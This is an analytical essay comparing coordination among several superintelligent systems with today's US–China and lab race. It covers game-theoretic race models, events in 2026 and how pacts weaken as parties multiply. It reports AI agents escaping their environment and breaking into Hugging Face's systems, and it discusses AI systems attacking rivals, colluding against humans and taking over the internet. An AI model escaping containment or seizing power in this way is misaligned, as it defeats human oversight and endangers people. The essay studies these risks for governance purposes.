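# Coordination among many superintelligent systems compared with today's AI race

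## The two coordination problems

A few companies and two leading states are building ever more capable AI, and each finds it hard to slow down while the others keep going. If they succeed, there may eventually be several AI systems far more capable than any person. Those systems, or their owners, would then need to reach and keep agreements with one another. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether this will be harder than the coordination labs and governments face today. Some expect it to be easier, because software may allow kinds of inspection and promise that aren't possible between people. Others expect it to be harder, because they think conflicts will be faster and the prizes larger. They draw on game theory, international relations and the history of arms control.

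In today's AI race, a few labs compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, to build more capable AI. American leaders openly describe it as a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They also quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so part of the contest may rest on what each side believes about the other. To coordinate, the parties would have to agree on how fast to build and how much care to take. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the American choice as one between a US-led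 project that seeks unilateral advantage and a multilateral control regime that includes China.

The later problem begins where the earlier one ends, once several superintelligent systems have been built. The parties have to keep the peace, share out resources and restrain newcomers, since one more entrant could upset any balance they have reached. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a bargain of this kind, in which a dominant power promises not to interfere with other states and shares the peaceful benefits of its AI, and a non-proliferation regime follows. If several powers hold such systems, none of them can offer that bargain alone, so they would first have to agree on it among themselves.

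### How many superintelligences to expect

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary somewhat, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts only "economically relevant domains". A multipolar world has several superintelligent systems, none of which can dictate to the rest.

Writers usually contrast a world of many superintelligent systems with a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also includes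 a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another and outsiders benefit from joining. All of these can solve global coordination problems.

Bostrom's definition is so broad that a multipolar world would become a singleton if its members learned to keep every important agreement, even if none of them conquered the others. He thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which is a much weaker prediction than that one machine will rule.

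Much writing about AI has assumed the one machine all the same, as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) remarks. The reasoning runs through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Two philosophers, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, have turned that reasoning into a model. Suppose one AI reaches a dangerous level of capability before another. Call the interval between them the lag. Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out a strike that would permanently disempower its rival, and defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself. If both take equally long to develop, the leader wins outright whenever

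attack time < lag + defence time.

Someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack might assign a probability of 0.91 to the lag exceeding the attack time. The case where the lag is short but defence is slower than attack adds 0.01, so the chance of a single winner is at least 0.92. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack of 30 and a defence of 3, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a much lower probability, about 0.003.

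The outcome therefore depends mostly on the lag between the leader and its rivals, which shrinks as more developers enter the field. Extra rivals also make the leader's task harder, because it has to divide its resources among the attacks and still beat every rival in time. A system unsure whether it is the leader has a further reason to defend itself instead of striking. For these reasons, the present race among several labs looks more likely to end in a multipolar world, though a sudden acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own development, could still turn a small lead into a large one.

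The model is about AI systems that seek power and act for themselves. In its simplest form, they attack automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider systems that weigh costs, and still expect attacks unless failure carries a substantial penalty. A rival with nuclear weapons might be able to impose that penalty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse address a narrower question, whether growth in space would let a first mover shut others out. In an abstract in Forethought's *Our research* listings, they put about 85% on a big but recoverable lead and about 5% on a decisive strategic advantage.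 These estimates differ so widely that they support treating a multipolar world only as a serious possibility.

### Who would be agreeing with whom

The parties in a multipolar world could be people or machines. Owner-controlled systems do what a particular state, company or person wants. Independent systems pursue their own aims, because their makers either lost control of them or released them deliberately. Coordination can be harder than in today's AI race for one kind of system but not the other.

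If two independent AI systems could read each other's code well enough to predict what each will do, each could learn whether the other would keep an agreement, because the program is itself the party to the agreement. But if Beijing could read the code of an American system built to obey the president, it would learn only that the system will keep the treaty until the president orders otherwise, which Beijing already knew. Making AI systems faithful to their owners therefore leaves the owners' quarrels in place. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* goes further and argues that today's developers are better placed to prevent conflict between AI systems than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed them.

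People who debate the subject often conflate three questions: whether humans can agree about AI, whether AI systems can agree with each other, and whether people can govern the result. The answer can be yes to one and no to another. States might agree on slow, careful development and still produce systems that later fight. Coordination between AI systems benefits people only under further assumptions, since two independent systems might fully comply with a treaty that divides the world's electricity between them and leaves none for anyone else. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) allows for this kind of outcome by listing collusion among AI systems against humans alongside competition among them.

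### Three games

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties like less than another they could have reached by agreement. Three small games show different ways this can happen. In each table, A chooses the row and B chooses the column. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

The prisoner's dilemma, with racing and holding back as the two moves, looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
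|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could each have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, any payoffs create this dilemma if defecting against a cooperator beats joint cooperation, joint cooperation beats joint defection, and cooperating with a defector is worst. Solving it requires changing the payoff from defection, for example through an enforceable penalty or the prospect of losing future cooperation. With the payoffs above, if a betrayed player never cooperates again, holding back is the better choice when the chance of another round is greater than one in two.

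The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, changes the numbers slightly:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, neither party gains by racing when the other holds back. But racing guarantees 3, while holding back alone yields nothing. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, so A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will hold back. The parties can solve the game if each has good enough evidence of what the other will do. Moving in turn also works, because once A has visibly held back, B does best to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would do best to race and get 5.

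In the Bach-or-Stravinsky game, two people want to attend a concert together but have different favourites. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give these payoffs:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither player is tempted to cheat in this game. Once both are at the Bach concert, B loses by walking out. But they can still end up with nothing if each holds out for the concert they prefer. This is the simplest example of a bargaining problem, in which the parties gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. To solve it, they need a rule for choosing that both accept, such as a coin toss that both can see, which gives each 2.5 on average. When one side has more to gain, as in most real treaties, a coin toss is no longer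 the obvious choice, because different ideas of fairness can lead to different rules.

The payoffs determine which game the present race resembles. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the same two states can be locked into racing, face an assurance game, or be content to pause, depending on how bad they think losing control of superintelligence would be and how much the winner stands to gain.

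It may be a mistake to look for a single game that describes the whole problem, as Fearon (1998) argues about international politics generally in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. States that want an arms treaty first have to choose among many possible treaties, which is a bargaining problem. Then they have to enforce the one they chose, which is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The longer the parties expect to live with a deal, the more the threat of retaliation can deter cheating, but the more reason they have to hold out for better terms at the start. Superintelligent systems that expected to last for centuries could therefore find it very hard to reach agreements, even if those agreements would be easy to enforce.

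### The claim and the five conditions

The disputed claim is that coordination among several superintelligent systems, or among their owners, would be harder than coordination in the present race. Rendall and colleagues give reasons for and against this. AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might let countries make binding commitments. But it would also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and it could make each side fear losing power to the other. A single overall verdict would hide these differences, so it makes sense to compare the two situations separately on five conditions: the number of parties, verification, commitment, the division of gains, and the time available to react.

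The number of parties matters most when a single defector can spoil everything. Suppose A, in the assurance game above, needs every other party to hold back and is 90% confident that each will. With one other party, that is above the 75% A requires, so A holds back. With three who decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is about 73%, so A races, even though each party is as trustworthy as before.

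Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It can raise that 90%, and it lets a party know when retaliation is due. It cannot solve a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later benefit from breaking it. Even if inspectors confirm that a rising power is complying fully today, its neighbours may have reason to doubt what it will do in ten years. Parties that can check and bind one another may still fail to agree because each wants the larger share, as in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game.

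In repeated play, the threat of retaliation restrains a cheat only if the victim survives to the next round. Under offence dominance, where attacking takes fewer resources or is more effective than defending, a fast enough strike may prevent that. The 0 in the prisoner's dilemma then represents the victim's destruction, and the one-in-two calculation no longer applies. Speed also weakens verification, since an inspection that takes a month is little use against a breach that succeeds in an hour.

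### What history can show

Past agreements are the only record of which promises between rivals held, and all of them were made by people or human organisations. A past case can show that an arrangement can work, or that an obstacle was enough to stop a deal both sides wanted. But we can't use it to estimate how often agreements would succeed between new kinds of parties, such as superintelligent systems. A treaty's success can also be misleading, since it may have held because it required its signatories to give up very little.

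Such cases apply best to owner-controlled systems, because human leaders would still be signing and breaking the treaties. For independent systems, the cases are most useful where the outcome followed from the payoffs and from what each side could observe. If a state cheated because inspectors could not enter a building, any party that wanted an advantage might do the same. A settlement that depended on exhaustion, or on leaders' fear for their families, is weaker evidence about machines. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI programmed to treat its opponent as a rational actor might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. If Payne is right, the crisis shows that two nuclear-armed governments can step back under pressure, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of two machines.

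## How hard coordination is in the present race

We need to know how hard coordination is now to judge whether it would be harder among superintelligent systems, though the answer depends only partly on that. Theorists have modelled why rivals in an AI race cut corners and when they would do better to hold back. In 2026 the leading labs began publicly trying to slow down, which provides a short record of what they can agree on.

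### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

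A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, which matters a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and very little if they range from 0 to 20.

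Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But there was already a 1/*n* chance that this team would win, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

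*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and two teams at the maximum enmity, each settles on a safety of 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In a larger field, each team is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

Two further cases allow the teams to know more. In one, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

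| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams and extra enmity make the race more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of the teams' relative positions. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the second by a margin Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own at *s* − Δ or lower, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The second team therefore stops competing only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.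 A bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, while teams that know they are level take no precautions at all.

One exception is that when enmity is lower and skill counts for little, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when all capabilities are known and 56% when each team knows only its own. Another exception is that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against several rivals.

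The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI ends the race, that a safer product never attracts more customers, and that the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an agreement might let teams escape the equilibrium, but they don't model one, so their result about information has little bearing on treaty inspections. That result concerns knowing how capable a rival is, while an inspector would mainly report whether the rival was complying with the treaty.

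The name "enmity" is also slightly misleading, because in this model it measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. A team that thinks disaster would be ten times as bad for it as losing has an enmity of 0.1, however much it dislikes its rivals. Even in this model, teams that fear disaster enough can choose restraint. With μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams with an enmity of 0.1 both choose complete safety.

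### When holding back is the selfish choice

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that states understand this and act to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the work, but keeping them from doing so would give China more reason to attack.

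The same premises make winning dangerous. A system able to defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to lose control of, and the fast progress needed to open such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. If people did keep control, the few in charge could use the system to overpower their own government. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

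Because of these dangers, the paper treats the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. The threshold was 75% in the assurance game described earlier. If the real threshold is anywhere near 11%, even poor inspections could provide enough trust.

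In another example in *The Manhattan Trap*, cooperation requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would build unless it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. The threshold is higher here because this example weighs only loss of control against a Chinese victory, while the payoffs in the first example reflect all the dangers of racing, including war and a coup at home. An American president who expected to win without a war, and who trusted the people running the project, would be closer to the second example.

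Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a catastrophe has to be for restraint to be worthwhile. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses still tries to build superintelligence, but more slowly and with full safety, and one of the two eventually gets there first. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, so *W* = 1 means that the loser gets nothing.

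Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *Q* − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *Q* − 1.

Here *s*, the safety of racing, is 0.85. *Q* is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. *B*, the boost from racing, is (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

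For two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause without an agreement if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each does what it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

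The results are less encouraging when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. Once *C* reaches about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard will keep racing, even against a leader that has paused, until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these values "subversion". In this range, a careful leader can't rely on its example to make the laggard pause.

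Allowing very large catastrophe costs, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from the older race model, changes less than it appears to. If you rescale their payoffs so that a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, you get the older payoffs, with an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). A bigger difference is that the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can cut safety a little at a time, while the states in Roussel and colleagues' model can only race or pause. No state can announce a pause and then cheat slightly, so some of the model's optimism comes from leaving out small violations. The model also has only two players and ends when one succeeds. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium.

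These models differ less in their logic than in their assumptions about how frightened the parties are and what they fear. In the summer of 2026, the people running the labs became noticeably more frightened.

### What labs and governments did in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

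In August, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model.

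The most important public move came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of agents had worked together as a "fanatically devoted collective" in the Hugging Face attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

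The essay has a three-step plan. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whether or not anyone followed. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

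*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival labs expressed support within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. None of the statements Berkowitz quotes includes a speed, date or penalty.

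In September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praises these steps and notes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends outside evaluators across the industry. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either government builds.

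That second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes the delay as very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

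In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, considers the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. The delay sets Anthropic back six weeks in its race with OpenAI and Google, which are not obliged to wait. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so labs want to slow down together.

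The speed limit in Amodei's outline would apply to rivals too. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

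Very little of this is enforceable. The clearest enforcement came earlier in the summer and concerned finished models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Some states have passed their own frontier AI laws, and in September the sponsors of three of them called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Legislation has mostly stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may try to pass a bill, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may be unreceptive.

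| Step in 2026 | Kind | What keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5; delay of GPT-5.6 | Enforced | US government power over releases |
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement (July) | Request | Nothing |
| OpenAI's partial pause (August) | Unilateral | OpenAI's own decision |
| Support for Amodei's call (September) | Pledge without terms | The reputations of those who gave it |
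| Evaluators inside Anthropic (from September) | Unilateral | Anthropic's promise, and what the evaluators report |
| US–China incident hotline (September) | Arrangement between governments | Each side's willingness to use it |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait (November) | Unilateral | Anthropic's own decision |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Proposed law | Nothing, unless Congress acts |

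The US government can evidently stop a company from offering a model, but it did not limit how fast a company could train the next one in any of these cases.

### Should this be easy?

In April, before any of this happened, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned the usual assumption that coordinating to limit AI risk is incredibly hard (*An easy coordination problem?*, 2026). She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet all keep building it. They are also some of the most powerful, wealthy and capable people in the world, and she asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided they wanted one. They would need China's leader to agree, but she questioned whether they really have no way to reach him and nothing to offer him. She suspects that they aren't trying as hard as they could.

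Events in September partly supported this. The same four people endorsed a slower pace within a single day, which many would have thought impossible in April. But agreeing that everyone should slow down is relatively easy. Grace's question assumes that the four have already decided to pause together, and making that decision may be the hard part, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Commercial pressure might put the labs in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July, labs were converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that none could slow down alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking of a $30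 trillion market. He concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself.

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage safety. When Anthropic hires someone drawn by one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that take little time or money, such as publishing safety research. A lab that falls six months behind may lose customers and staff even if it had good reasons for the delay.

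The labs' reactions when one of them moves first can show which game they are in. Rivals in an assurance game should respond to Anthropic's six-week delay by slowing down too, while rivals in a prisoner's dilemma should use the time to get ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, in effect challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to run this test when he told them to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Anthropic has now partly met that challenge. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, OpenAI also wants to pace itself, but a wish to slow down is weaker evidence than a delay that costs money.

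OpenAI promised years ago, in its charter, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But nobody outside the company can enforce this promise, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough.

Antitrust law is a different kind of obstacle. Competition authorities exist to prevent agreements like the one Grace half suggests, in which four competitors agree by telephone to hold back their products. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways for labs to stop when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Each lab could pause voluntarily under public pressure, the labs could agree among themselves to pause, they could hire one auditor and all pause if any of their models failed its tests, or the law could require them to test and pause. The proposal identifies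 antitrust law as a particular difficulty, and the mutual pause and the shared auditor seem the most likely to break it because they rest on agreements between competitors. Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But a government that wanted the labs to coordinate could permit it, so this obstacle would disappear if the politics changed.

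Distrust between the United States and China is much harder to remove. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, so the United States couldn't do it alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American labs resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

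China's intentions are unclear. Berkowitz reports that nobody there is similarly alarmed, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has decided to race to superintelligence at all. Both could be true, since Chinese companies might build quickly for commercial reasons while their government has no plan to reach superintelligence first. In that case, there may be more time for a deal than people in the American debate assume, but Beijing may also be less afraid and so less motivated to make one.

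The American offer is also not very attractive to China. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic wants democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". From Beijing's point of view, this amounts to an invitation to slow down while staying behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state in that position may keep racing even though the leader has paused. Grace asks whether the Americans have anything that China's leader wants. They do, chips above all, but many Americans think that giving those up would be more dangerous than the race.

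Grace is probably right that the labs' leaders could do more. American companies mainly lack a rule that applies to all of them, and they have begun to ask for one. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so the two countries would have to want a deal themselves.

### What helps today

Coordination is easier because there are so few parties. Four chief executives run the biggest labs, so all of them could take a position in a single day. Roussel and colleagues think it is reasonable to model only two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated. In the *Racing to the Precipice* figures above, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when enmity is high and everyone's capabilities are known.

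Scarce chips limit how many projects can compete. *The Manhattan Trap* says that a project to build superintelligence would, with current methods, need enormous data centres that other states could easily observe. Governments can therefore count the hardware, and the export controls show that they can restrict it. Democracies' lead in computing power, which Anthropic calls substantial, also gives American labs some room to slow down without falling behind. But these advantages depend on how AI is trained. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, or to use far fewer chips, a project will be easier to start and hide.

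People also still make the important decisions. Chief executives have to consider regulators, investors and staff who might leave, and politicians have to consider voters. More than a thousand of the companies' staff have now signed a request for ways to slow down. Having to consider so many people makes coordination slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislators and diplomats still have some chance of keeping up as long as new models take months to develop, but that chance will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

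Finally, the parties share a danger. Unlike the sides in an ordinary arms race, each has reason to fear its own weapons as well as the other's. OpenAI's own agents escaped in August, and Amodei wants every lab to act as if the incident had happened to it. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated will feel much less pressure to coordinate, and Stanton reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

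Uncertainty about the technology also makes restraint easier, because neither side can be sure that sprinting would gain it anything. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, σ measures this uncertainty. When two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes each more willing to pause. A state will match a rival's pause if a catastrophe is at least 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, down from 1.6 times. It will pause alone at 2.2 times, down from 8.9. States that already had superintelligent systems would no longer be restrained by this uncertainty.

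## How many parties there are and how easily new ones appear

Only a handful of labs and two governments would have to agree to slow the present race. A world with many superintelligent systems might begin with equally few parties, since the first systems would probably belong to those leading the race today. But later developers may be able to build such systems more cheaply, and each new owner would add a party that could break an agreement.

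### Why large groups find agreement harder

Suppose a pact fails as soon as anyone breaks it, and each party keeps it for a year with probability 0.95. If *n* parties decide independently, the pact survives the year with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.90 for two parties, 0.63 for nine and 0.08 for fifty. For a pact among fifty parties to be as likely to survive as one between two, each of the fifty would have to keep it with probability of about 0.998.

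Extra parties probably make each one less reliable as well. If only two states have signed a treaty and one finds evidence of cheating, it knows who cheated. If fifty have signed, a cheater can hope that nobody will identify it. Retaliation is also harder to target. The usual threat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to stop cooperating, but in a large group this also punishes everyone who kept their word, so the victims may choose to ignore a small breach.

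Large groups also suffer from free riding, in which a party enjoys a shared benefit but leaves others to provide it. This problem is the central subject of the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose investigating a suspicious data centre costs 10 and produces a safety benefit worth 50, shared equally among the parties. With two parties, each gains 25, so either would pay for the investigation alone. With nine, each gains less than 6, so they all wait for someone else to do it. Olson noted an exception when one member has an unusually large stake. If one of the nine got 40% of the benefit, it would gain 20 and would still pay. A pact with many members can therefore work if one or two large powers care enough to enforce it.

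### What the simple calculation leaves out

The figures above assume that one party's decision tells you nothing about another's. In practice, the same crisis may tempt several parties at once. Suppose that nine years in ten are quiet, and each party keeps the pact with probability 0.99. In the tenth year there is a crisis, and the probability falls to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the pact's prospects are quite different, as they also are if the pact can absorb a single breach:

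| Parties | Independent decisions | Breaches cluster in crisis years | Independent decisions, but the pact can absorb one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.90 | 0.92 | Does not apply |
| **9** | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| **50** | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Clustering makes the pact more likely to survive a typical year, but it also makes failures worse, because three or four of the nine parties would break it together in a crisis year.

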